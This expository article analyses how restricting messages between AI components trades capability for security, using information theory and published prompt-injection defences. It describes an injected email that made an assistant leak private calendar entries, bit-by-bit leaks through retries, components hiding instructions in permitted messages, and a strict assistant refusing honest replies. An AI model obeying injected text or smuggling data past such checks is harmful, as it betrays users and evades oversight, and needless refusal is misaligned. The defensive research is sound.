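# The capability cost of narrow interfaces between AI components

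## What a narrow interface is and why safety designs use one

Many AI assistants that act on a user's behalf consist of several models and ordinary programs that pass messages to one another. A narrow interface limits those messages, for example to a number, a choice from a fixed list, or a note of a few words. Designers set such limits mostly for safety, but the part of the system that has to act may then lack information it needs, which makes the system worse at its job.

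An assistant that arranges meetings by email has to read messages from strangers. When the user asks for a meeting with an outsider, the assistant writes to that person, reads the reply, checks the user's calendar, and either writes again or books a slot. The reply may contain instructions, and if the model obeys them instead of only reading them, security researchers call it prompt injection. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built two versions of this assistant, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the ordinary version, a single model saw both the email thread and the calendar. The researchers had the recipient reply that they would love to meet but first needed the week's calendar, including event descriptions, and the assistant leaked private entries in 63% of the threads.

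The attack failed every time against the safer version, in which one model read the emails and could do nothing else, while another could see and change the calendar but never saw the emails. The reading model sent the acting model a list of suggested times, each chosen from slots the designers had set in advance. The meeting description was passed in a variable that the acting model could insert into the calendar entry but could not read.

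A component is any part of such a system that takes input and produces output, usually a model with its own prompt. The interface between two components is the agreed form of the messages that one (the sender) writes and the other (the receiver) has to act on. In the scheduling assistant, the sender is a quarantined model, which reads untrusted material but cannot act, and the receiver is a privileged model, which can act but does not read that material. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) credits this division of labour to the programmer Simon Willison. An interface's width is the number of different messages it allows. Capability cost is the system's score on its task with a wide interface minus its score with the narrow one, with everything else about the system unchanged.

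### Counting the width

The width of an interface is usually measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured the information in a choice among equally likely messages by the logarithm of their number, which gives bits when the base is 2. A yes/no field allows two messages, so it is 1 bit wide. A choice among 16 options is 4 bits wide, because 2⁴ = 16. Because the measure is logarithmic, the widths of independent fields add, so a yes/no field together with a choice among 16 options allows 32 messages and is 5 bits wide.

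Jacob and colleagues also built a shopping assistant in which the quarantined model turned each customer review into two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. Each score has 11 possible values, so a pair has 121 and can carry at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9, bits, however long the review is. The same calculation works for any set of fields.

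| What the sender may send | Possible messages | Width in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 16 options | 16 | 4 |
| One hour-long slot in a week, 8:00 to 17:00 daily | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| An ordered list of up to three of those slots | 254,080 | 18.0 |
| A 64-bit integer | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| 100 characters, letters and spaces only | 27¹⁰⁰ | about 475 |

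The width of lists and numbers is easy to underestimate. Letting the stranger suggest three slots instead of one triples the width, and the width is unlimited if the list can be any length. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists so that nobody can use one to encode an instruction. A whole number without a stated range also has unlimited width, since enough digits can encode any text. Even a 64-bit number has room for eight ordinary characters. For free text, people usually count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token adds at most 16.6 bits.

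The bits that pass through an interface also add up over time, so twenty yes/no answers in one run make 20 bits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a defence that keeps the planning model away from untrusted data. Whether the security policy blocked a run could depend on a secret, which revealed one bit. A loop outside the monitored code retried blocked runs, so an attacker could repeat the process until they had the whole secret.

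Width is only a ceiling. A message that everyone could have guessed carries little, however many alternatives the format allows, and entropy puts a number on this. It is the average unpredictability of the message,

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where p(m) is the probability of message m. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A loaded die in Learned-Miller's *Entropy and Mutual Information* (2013) shows one number half the time, another a quarter of the time, two more an eighth of the time each, and the remaining two never; its entropy is 1.75 bits. Entropy reaches the full width only when all messages are equally likely. If nine strangers in ten accept the proposed time, a field for "accepted: yes or no" is 1 bit wide but carries 0.47 bits on average. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly half, so the 100-character note in the table would carry something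 like 240 bits.

Even an unpredictable message may be useless. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, or, as Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, put it, how far knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reports only whether the number is even. Six possibilities shrink to three, the uncertainty falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, and the mutual information is 1 bit. A report on some other die would have zero mutual information with this one. In an interface, the two quantities are the message and whatever the receiver has to get right. A sender that described the stranger's prose style in detail and left out the date would use a lot of width for almost no mutual information with the booking. Writing Y for what the receiver needs to know and N for the number of allowed messages, the three measures line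 up as

I(M; Y) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ N.

An interface's width doesn't measure the importance of the messages it carries. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* points out that a single bit can select between the word "Yes" and the full text of the King James Bible. Similarly, a yes/no field is still 1 bit wide if "yes" makes the receiver wipe a disk. Width limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but how bad each outcome can be depends on what the designers have made the receiver do.

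### What narrowing does for safety

A narrow interface between AI components can be too small to carry a harmful instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If one model reads everything, an attacker can put instructions in a file telling the model to send them other documents. In the paper's design, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it contains an invoice. A doctored file can then do no more harm than being mistaken for an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by planting a fake one.

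*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in the security rules of an agent called FIDES. It ranks types of answer by capacity, from yes/no at the bottom, through a choice from a list, to free text at the top. A rule can then allow a consequential action based on a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text, because the text influences the action by at most 1 bit, but forbid the same action based on a free-text answer. This limit holds however clever the attack is. Training a model to resist attacks gives no such assurance. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attack system GPT-Red consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

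A lie that fits the format still gets through. The stranger can suggest times with no intention of turning up, and a fake review can earn a 10. Jacob and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this kind of deception.

Small sets of messages are also easier to check. With 121 possible messages, a tester can run the receiver on every one before anybody uses the system. At 18 bits the same test takes about a quarter of a million runs, which is tedious but possible, and at 40 bits it takes about a trillion. Even with few messages the test is incomplete, because the receiver also uses the user's request and calendar, which vary, and because a language model may respond differently to the same input. Free text has too many possible messages to test this way, but a person or a program can read a short note before it goes through. Reading a message may not show whether it is safe, however. Garby and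 colleagues criticize the FIDES rule, which admits small values, because on a given run one cannot tell whether an admitted value was a harmless answer or a leak.

The most ambitious reason for narrowing interfaces is to divide a system's abilities among components so that no single one has everything a harm requires. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many harms require several abilities at once. For example, an injected instruction can leak a secret only if the system holds private data, takes in untrusted text and can send messages out. If one component does all three, the whole path from hostile text to leaked secret can run inside a single model, where it is hard to observe. Dividing these abilities forces the leak to cross an interface, where designers can log, filter, slow down or block what passes. In the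 scheduling assistant, for instance, the model that reads the stranger's email has no access to the calendar.

Hyland and colleagues call a system built on this principle a bounded multi-agent system. Each component has deliberate limits on its information, computing power, authority or tools, and together the components do what none could do alone. Limiting the components is not enough, because two that can exchange unrestricted text may jointly recover every ability the designers meant to keep apart, and may be as hard to follow as one large model.

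Hyland and colleagues list many of the proposal's weak points. A component can hide forbidden information in a permitted message, as when a planner slips instructions into a search query. A coordinator with access to everything recreates the single powerful model. The system as a whole can also do harm even when each component keeps to its own contract, so Hyland and colleagues want theorems establishing when local guarantees still hold once components are combined. Without such theorems, they write, modularity is an engineering heuristic. In the full paper they also grant that some work, such as open-ended research, may not divide cleanly, and that bounded systems deliver less general capability per unit of computing. They judge this loss well worth accepting but have not measured it, and benchmarks that compare bounded systems with single models on matched tasks and budgets are still on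 their list of open problems.

### Amount, form and view

"Narrow interface" can refer to different restrictions, including limits on amount and limits on form, and each can lower performance for its own reason. A limit on amount caps how much content the sender can pass on. For example, the acting model may learn that Friday at 15:00 suits a stranger, but not how strongly the stranger prefers it. A limit on form restricts how the sender writes. A template with one text field of unlimited length has room for all the content, but a model may still do worse because it has to fill in the template. A 100-character note in plain English allows little content but leaves the form free.

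A limit on view restricts which parts of the task a component sees. In the Chrome browser, for example, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic approves or vetoes each action the browsing agent proposes (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Parker concedes that the critic has less context but says it also has a simpler job. The post gives no figures on how often the missing context leads to a wrong veto. Other designs restrict view much further by splitting a line of reasoning among workers who each see only a fragment.

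The scheduling assistant combines all three restrictions, as do many real designs. When such a system does worse than a single model doing the same task, we can't tell from the drop alone which restriction caused it, and each has a different remedy. If the message lacks needed content, an extra field would restore it. If the template is the problem, the sender could reason in free text before filling it in. Neither change helps if the task requires one component to see the email and the calendar together.

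### Why the cost matters

Teams will turn off a safe design that loses too much performance. In the scheduling test, with no attack under way, the narrow version booked a workable slot in 91% of threads and the ordinary version in 90%, so the restriction caused no measurable loss across the 100 threads. Jacob and colleagues also restricted a bug-fixing agent, this time on GPT-5.2, and the share of bugs it fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, a loss of about a third that gives a team a strong reason to go back to the unprotected agent.

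Other defences of this family have had similar problems. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its performance on a set of banking tasks, though that loss comes from enforcing rules on data and not from the narrow interface alone. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the extreme case, a strict two-model email assistant that refuses to send even an honest reply. In the same paper, an assistant that needs approval for each exact message still delivers the user's replies and meets the paper's definition of security, so security did not require the refusal.

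Jacob and colleagues attribute the bug-fixing loss to the task. A booking needs little from an email beyond a time slot, whereas the clues in a bug report are scattered through its prose, and the fields in their interface couldn't hold most of them. That is plausible, but the protected bug-fixer also had a planning model and a judge that the ordinary one lacked, so the 23-point loss doesn't isolate the effect of the narrow interface.

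## The smallest loss a given width allows

Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment also can't show whether better use of the same fields would have avoided the loss. We can use information theory to answer the simpler question of how well the best possible sender and receiver could do with a message of a given width. Improving the models can't remove the loss that would remain even with that sender and receiver.

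### What a message can lose

Let X be the sender's input, M the message and Y whatever the receiver has to get right. In the scheduling assistant, X is the email thread and Y might be the slot the stranger wants. The sender writes M from X alone, so Y can affect M only through X. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A message can't hold more information about the answer than the input it came from. The proof splits the information that X and M jointly give about Y in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

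I(X, M; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(M; Y | X) = I(M; Y) + I(X; Y | M).

Someone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from M, so I(M; Y | X) is zero. Rearranging gives

I(X; Y) − I(M; Y) = I(X; Y | M) ≥ 0.

The left side is the information loss, and the right side is the information the full input would still add for a receiver who had read the message. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, notes that processing can make data less noisy or easier to compute with, but can't create information.

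Log loss turns this into a measure of performance. The receiver gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 bits if q is 1, 1 bit if q is one half, and 2 bits if q is one quarter. Courtade and Weissman (2011) prove in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss* that a receiver's expected log loss is at least H(Y | M), the uncertainty about Y that remains after reading the message. A receiver reaches this minimum by reporting the true probabilities given the message. Any other forecast raises the expected loss by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is never negative.

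Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty, so H(Y | M) = H(Y) − I(M; Y), and likewise H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y). Substituting the second into the first gives

best log loss after M = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y) − I(M; Y).

The first term is the loss of an ideal wide baseline. If the email is vague about the day, even a receiver that reads all of it will be unsure. Together, the other two terms are exactly the loss that the interface adds. A message chosen from N possible messages carries at most log₂ N bits, so the added loss is at least I(X; Y) − log₂ N.

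### Sixteen answers and two bits

Suppose a question has 16 equally likely answers, the sender's input determines which one is right, and the message is 2 bits wide. The input holds 4 bits of information about the answer and the message can carry at most 2 of them, so the log loss is at least 2 bits. The sender can reach that minimum by dividing the answers into four groups of four and sending which group contains the right answer. The receiver then gives each answer in that group a probability of one quarter.

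The result looks much worse if the receiver has to commit to one answer. Four messages can trigger at most four different answers, so the receiver is right in at most 4 of the 16 cases and wrong in at least 75%. Guessing at random doesn't lower this error. With N messages and K equally likely answers, the error is at least 1 − N/K, and a theorem in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (2011) gives the same bound for a single case. Codes with the same accuracy can still differ in log loss. If the sender uses three messages to name one answer each and the fourth for the other 13, the receiver is also right 25% of the time, but the log loss is 3.0 bits.

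The standard theory of lossy compression gives a much lower error for the same width. Its central quantity is the rate-distortion function R(D), the fewest bits per case that keep the average error at D or below. Formally, it is the smallest mutual information between the true answer and the receiver's guess, over all ways of guessing with an average error of at most D. Bajić (2025), in *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines*, gives the formula for K equally likely answers:

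R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1).

Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. Identifying the answer exactly takes log₂ K bits. Someone who had only the receiver's guess would need h(D) bits to learn whether it was wrong. In the fraction D of cases where it was wrong, they would need another log₂(K − 1) bits to learn which other answer was right. A system that is allowed an error rate of D doesn't need to send those bits. For 16 answers and 2 bits, the equation becomes 2 = 4 − h(D) − D log₂ 15, so the error rate D is about 29%.

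| Width in bits | Lowest error, one message per case | Lowest error, many cases coded together | Lowest log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 4 |
| 1 | 88% | 51% | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 29% | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Coding cases together reduces the error even with only two cases and 4 bits to share. The sender can use all 4 bits on the first answer and leave the receiver to guess the second. The first is then always right and the second is right one time in 16, so the error falls from 75% to 47%. For 100 cases, sender and receiver can agree in advance on a list of 2²⁰⁰ sequences of answers, and the sender transmits the index of the sequence that matches the most true answers. With good lists, the error approaches 29% as the blocks of cases get longer. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a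 tutorial, stresses that R(D) describes this limit of infinitely long blocks, while real systems have finite memory and limited time.

An agent that sends one message per task faces the 75% loss. The scheduling assistant, for example, cannot pool its cases because it has to reply to one stranger before the next hundred have written. Pooling would also weaken the safety case, because 100 cases at 2 bits each make one 200-bit message, which has room for 42 letters. The gap in accuracy between pooled and single messages grows with the number of possible answers. With 1,000 equally likely labels and 5 bits per case, pooling can get about 60% right, and single messages can get 3.2% right.

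The loss is often smaller on real tasks than in this example. If four of the 16 answers account for 90% of cases, a 2-bit message can specify which of the four is correct, and the error rate is 10%. A receiver that can check its answers may not have to commit to one. For example, a bug-fixing agent that is told the fault is in one of four functions can try a repair in each and run the tests.

### Which distinctions matter

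Someone must decide which errors count before the rate-distortion function can be computed. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses recorded speech to show why this is difficult. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the task is to transcribe the speech or identify the speaker.

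Their solution is to name the variable of interest, Y, and look for the way of writing messages that minimizes

I(M; X) − β I(M; Y).

The first term is how much the message keeps of the input, the second is how much it keeps about Y, and β sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 the best message is the same for every input, and as β grows the best message becomes more and more detailed. The solution sends input x to message m with a probability proportional to

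p(m) · exp(−β · D_KL[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | m)]),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast a reader could make from the full input and the forecast from the message. Inputs that lead to the same forecast can share a message without loss, and if the message has to shrink further, the cheapest inputs to merge are those with similar forecasts. Averaged over all cases, this divergence equals I(X; Y) − I(M; Y), which is the cost of the interface under log loss. Tishby and colleagues arrived at it by another route, and according to the survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) the connection to log loss came later.

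The method has two drawbacks as a design tool. It requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody knows for emails and bookings, although trained encoders can learn an approximation from examples. It also penalizes the average information in a message, whereas a security limit caps the number of possible messages.

A lossless message therefore needs one possible value for each distinct forecast, or for each distinct best action if the receiver only has to act, regardless of the input's size. A forty-page contract needs 1 bit if the only decision is whether to sign it. Bajić gives examples from computer vision. The sensors on a self-driving car can produce 40 gigabits per second, but a thousandth of that is enough to detect the surrounding objects equally well. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits, but naming which of 1,000 categories it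 belongs to takes at most 10 bits. A full list of the objects in a scene, with up to 15 objects of 80 kinds in 98 possible positions, takes about 150 bits.

At high accuracy, existing compression systems use far more bits than these minimums. They use at least ten times as many for classifying three-dimensional scans, at least a hundred times as many for classifying photographs, and roughly a thousand times as many for detecting objects. Bajić's simplest case, handwritten digits, suggests how to close the gap. A learned compressor allowed 99.1% accuracy at 5.7 bits per image, while running an older classifier on the sender's side and sending only the digit gives 99.44% accuracy at 4 bits.

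The message can be that short because the sender has done the whole task. This has a drawback in a defence against prompt injection, because the component that reads the hostile text also makes the decision. The sender also needs to be given the question it must answer. If it holds 20 independent yes/no facts and the receiver might need any one of them, it has to send all 20 bits to guarantee that the right one is included, unless the receiver can first request the one it needs.

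### What the receiver already knows

Suppose sender and receiver both know that the right one of the 16 answers is on a shortlist of four. The same 2 bits can now give its position on the shortlist, and the error falls from 75% to zero. The scheduling assistant chooses among 63 slots, but if the user has only four free hours and both models have the list, 2 bits are enough to identify the slot. Information the receiver has apart from the message is called side information, S. With it, the extra log loss from the interface becomes I(X; Y | M, S), so the sender can leave out what S already supplies without increasing the loss.

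The sender can often save these bits without even seeing S. Slepian and Wolf proved this in 1973 for exact reconstruction, and Wyner and Ziv extended it in 1976 to reconstruction with errors. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, applies the Wyner–Ziv formula to AI agents:

R(D) = min [I(X; U) − I(S; U)].

U is a description of the input, and the minimum is over all descriptions that are accurate enough once the receiver combines them with S. The sender only has to send the part of the description that the receiver couldn't work out from S. In the shortlist example, the rate for zero error is 2 bits per case, whether or not the sender has the shortlist. Courtade and Weissman treat the related problem of two senders who see different evidence and report separately to one receiver. Each sender can leave out what the other's message already reveals.

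These results again hold for long blocks. With one message per case, the result depends on which shortlists can occur. If the 16 answers form four fixed groups of four and the shortlist is always one of them, the sender can transmit the answer's position within its group without knowing which group the receiver has, so 2 bits are enough. If any four answers can make up the shortlist, a sender that can't see it will sometimes use the same message for two answers on it, and the best 2-bit code has an error of 27%.

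Showing the sender the shortlist removes that error. In a design with a quarantined and a privileged model, the shortlist travels from the trusted side to the untrusted one, so it doesn't widen the attacker's channel to the model that can act. But it reveals private information, such as the user's free hours, to the model that reads the attacker's text.

### Errors that compound

When an agent takes many steps, an error that one message leaves uncorrected can grow before the next arrives. Control theorists have studied this problem in machines that receive limited feedback. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, model it as

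xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + zₙ − uₙ,

where xₙ is the error at step n, a is the factor by which it grows, zₙ is a fresh disturbance and uₙ is the controller's correction. At every step the controller receives one of N messages about the error. The controller can keep the error from growing without limit only if N is at least a, rounded down, plus one. An error that multiplies by four therefore needs five messages per step, or 2.32 bits.

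The reason is easiest to see when the disturbance has a maximum size. Suppose the controller knows that the error lies somewhere in an interval of length L. One of N messages can narrow the interval to L/N. The system then stretches it fourfold and the disturbance adds as much as d, so the new length is 4L/N + d. With four messages this is L + d, so the uncertainty grows by d at every step without limit. With five it is 0.8L + d, and the length settles at 5d. Exactly 2 bits per step is therefore not quite enough, though the failure may be hard to notice in the first few steps.

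If the number of messages can vary from step to step, an average of about log₂ a bits is enough. This is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits its more general versions to Tatikonda and Mitter, Nair and Evans, and others. For a linear system with several independent errors, the required rate is the sum of the log₂ of each growth factor above one. An error that grows by a factor of less than two needs only 1 bit per step, even if the disturbances have no maximum size. In Kostina and colleagues' scheme, that bit usually gives the error's sign, but occasionally it indicates whether the error has left its expected range.

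For AI agents, the theorem suggests that a test of a single exchange can understate the loss from a narrow interface on a long task. Its requirement also conflicts with safety, because a hundred steps at more than 2 bits each add up to over 200 bits, and a designer worried about leaks would like to cap the total for the whole run. But the theorem gives no width for, say, a coding agent, because nobody knows the growth factor for its mistakes and its task isn't linear. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026), which simulates a walking machine, warns that the sum of logarithms isn't automatically the threshold for a nonlinear system. It adds that a system can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

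### Real senders and receivers

The limits so far assume that the sender encodes perfectly and the receiver draws every valid conclusion. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) objects that Shannon's measure assumes observers with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encryption to illustrate the problem. If the public key is known, an encrypted text determines the original, so both texts have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

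Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the receiver can use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and the usable information is the improvement over predicting without X. It equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible rule, but when V is smaller, processing the input can increase it, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

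For a real receiver, the log loss that an interface adds is H_V(Y | M) − H_V(Y | X), which can be negative. A model that misses a date buried in a long email thread may do better with a one-line note that gives the date. In principle, a receiver with the full thread could write itself the same note first, so a negative value is also a sign that the wide baseline uses its input poorly.

The ideal limits still cap what the narrow system can achieve. On the 16-answer task, no receiver can average more than 25% with a single 2-bit message and no side information. But the limits don't set a minimum for the measured loss in capability, because a real wide baseline can fall short of its own ideal. If a receiver finds the right answer in the full document only 20% of the time, a perfect 2-bit message would raise its score to 25%. A poor sender, however, can make the loss much larger than the ideal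 limits imply.

Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon's mutual information, which is hard to estimate for complicated inputs such as images or text. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information from a finite sample are reliable as long as the set of prediction rules isn't too complex. In practice, a team can run its actual receiver on the message and on the full input and compare the log losses.

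### A claimed critical rate

Nixon builds a receiver's limits into the theory from the start. The agents are simple controllers with a fixed number of memory states, and observation histories that no controller of a given size can tell apart form one class. A sender with more memory distinguishes more classes than the receiver does. Nixon derives a critical rate,

R_crit = log₂(number of sender's classes) − log₂(number of receiver's classes),

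and argues that below it no protocol can preserve the sender's intent. The paper suggests applying this to a human overseeing a more capable AI.

The 16-answer example with four fixed groups is a case of this. The sender distinguishes 16 classes and the receiver 4, so the critical rate is 2 bits. The lowest error is 75% with no message, 50% with 1 bit and zero with 2, so the critical rate is only the smallest width at which zero loss is possible. Nixon's main theorem makes the stronger claim that below the critical rate, the distortion (a measure of how far the receiver's beliefs and actions depart from the sender's) never falls below a fixed amount. But the proof in the appendix only establishes a lower bound equal to that amount multiplied by the probability that the receiver confuses two classes. If the confusable classes rarely come up, the guaranteed loss is tiny.

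The critical rate also depends heavily on its definition. In Nixon's main test environment, a chain of five states, the sender has 781 classes and the receiver 289, which gives 1.43 bits per step. Accounting for how often each class occurs gives 0.29 bits when the agents act at random and 0.08 when they act nearly optimally. Nixon highlights a reduction of up to 19 times but acknowledges that this compares the loosest definition with the tightest. Under a single definition, the reduction is 3.6 times.

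The experiments offer mixed support. At a fixed tolerance, distortion on the chain starts to drop quickly near 1.4 bits. On RockSample, a standard planning benchmark, it fell from above 0.73 to 0.52 when the rate passed the critical value, so much of the loss remained. In another test on the chain, Nixon tightened the tolerance as the runs grew from two to five observations. The critical rates were 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29 bits, but the code needed 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits. Each observation has five possible values, so there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 histories of up to those lengths, and numbering them in whole bits takes exactly as many bits as the code needed. The code therefore succeeded only once the message was wide enough to identify the entire history. This is consistent with a lower bound but doesn't show that anything changes near the critical rate.

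Nixon stresses that the language-model case is only an analogy. It reinterprets published results on a system in which Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, either answers a question or passes it to GPT-4, a choice that takes 1 bit to send. On a hard set of exam questions, choosing by the probability Mixtral gave to a single token worked worse than choosing at random, while choosing by the agreement among eight sampled answers worked well. Nixon sees this as consistent with crossing a critical rate, but both methods send one bit, and the second has better evidence for setting it. According to Nixon, estimating how many classes a real language model distinguishes is still an open problem, so nobody can yet calculate a critical rate for an interface between two such models.

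## Lost information, poor selection and poor use

Engineers can rarely calculate the ideal limit for a real interface, so when a narrow system does worse than its wide baseline, they have to find the cause by experiment. The message format may have no room for what the receiver needs. If there is room, the sender may still send the wrong content. Even if the right content arrives, the receiver may misread it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Chu and Shen (2026) separate these causes in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* using artificial tasks small enough to calculate the exact probability of every answer from the rules.

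They mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, open models from Alibaba with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and used a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B, as a check on another model family. In the monitoring task, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time, all see the result of a shared inspection, and together judge whether a machine is faulty. In the compatibility task, one agent knows what a customer ordered, another knows what the shop delivered, and the question is whether the product meets the order. In the lookup task, one agent has a table of yes/no repair decisions and another knows which error code to look up.

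### When honest probabilities aren't enough

A probability is an obvious choice for a narrow message. Each agent reports only its estimate of how likely the answer is to be "yes", without the evidence behind it.

Suppose an order and a delivery each involve one of two connector types, equally likely and independent of each other. One agent sees only the order, and another sees only the delivery. Each correctly reports a 50% chance that the two match, whichever type it sees. But anyone who knows both types can tell for certain whether they match.

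Let U be all the private evidence, S the information that everyone shares, and P the agents' exact probabilities. Chu and Shen define the loss from reporting only probabilities as

Δ_P = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

This is the information loss from the previous section, with P as the message. For the connectors, the first entropy is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the reports lose the whole answer. Chu and Shen measure in nats, which use natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats.

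In the monitoring task Δ_P is zero, because the sensors err independently. The receiver can add up the reported log odds and subtract the shared inspection wherever it has been counted twice:

log odds (all evidence) = Σ log odds (agent i) − (n − 1) · log odds (shared evidence).

Suppose an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault, and all three sensors agree. The inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and each sensor multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent reports 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but that counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, which is the correct probability. This correction gave the correct probability for all 32 patterns of readings from both Qwen models' reports.

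The full compatibility task adds a capacity and a temperature rating to the connector, which makes 64 combinations of order and product. Chu and Shen set aside four for development and tested on the other 60. Pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of them for all three models, and forwarding the facts to a reader gave the right answer in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly correct probabilities, so better estimates wouldn't have helped.

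A score of 44 out of 60 also makes the reports look more useful than they are. Only 18 of the 64 combinations are compatible, so always answering "no" is right for the other 46, and no way of combining the two exact reports can beat that. The reports do make the forecast probabilities slightly more accurate. Over all 64 combinations, the pooled forecasts have a log loss of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.59 for giving every pair a 28% chance of being compatible. An ideal combination of the reports would reach 0.44, so a small part of the loss comes from using a pooling formula that assumes the evidence is independent.

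To vary the information loss gradually, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor and one half of a two-bit code. Whether the two bits are equal is a further clue, but either bit alone is useless. Across nine settings, the predicted penalty Δ_P ranged from zero to 0.693 nats, and the measured penalty for Qwen3.5-27B was always within 0.020 nats of it. Since the formula is a theorem, the close match is mostly evidence that the 27B model reported and read almost perfectly. The 9B model did neither. In three settings where an ideal reader of all the evidence would have the same loss, the predicted penalty fell from 0.393 to 0.074 nats while the 9B model's measured penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375. An engineer who had only those measurements would wrongly conclude that passing probabilities loses the most information in the setting where it loses the least.

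Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people who exchange probabilities may not reach the conclusion they would have reached by exchanging evidence, as in the connector example, but that such cases are rare. For example, if 60% of orders and deliveries involve type A, an agent that sees type A reports a 60% chance of a match and one that sees type B reports 40%, so a receiver that knows these frequencies can infer the connector type from the number.

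Evidence sent this way is easily misread or lost. The standard pooling formula turns two reports of 40% into a 29% chance of a match, even though the match is certain. If the frequencies were 50.1% and 49.9%, rounding to whole percentages would erase the difference. A designer worried about attacks has good reason to round, because every extra decimal widens the interface.

Reporting only a preferred option loses more information than reporting a probability. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a puzzle in which two agents each hold every other clue in a sequence, and each clue's meaning depends on the ones before it. If the agents take turns reporting exact probabilities, every message adds a clue and they reach the full answer. If they report only the option they favour, they repeat the first agent's choice forever, and in a three-clue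 example that choice is wrong in a quarter of cases.

Real models gained less from probabilities. On a maze task where each agent saw half the map, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did no better with stated probabilities than with moves alone. Correcting the probabilities against past results at least doubled the success rate. But GPT-5.4-nano's preference for moving up or left was right only 3% of the time, and a crude rule that overrode it worked about as well as the full correction, so much of that model's gain came from fixing this one error.

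### The value of asking first

The lookup task comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input. The sender has a table of K yes/no entries and doesn't know which one the receiver needs, like the sender with 20 yes/no facts in the previous section.

If the sender has fewer than 2ᴷ possible messages, two different tables must share a message. Those tables differ in at least one entry, and a receiver that needs that entry will be wrong for one of them. Guaranteeing the right answer therefore takes K bits. Allowing an error rate of ε still requires at least K(1 − h(ε)) bits, by an argument in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), where h(ε) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability ε. For 1,024 entries and 10% errors, that is about 544 bits, compared with 1,024 bits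 for no errors.

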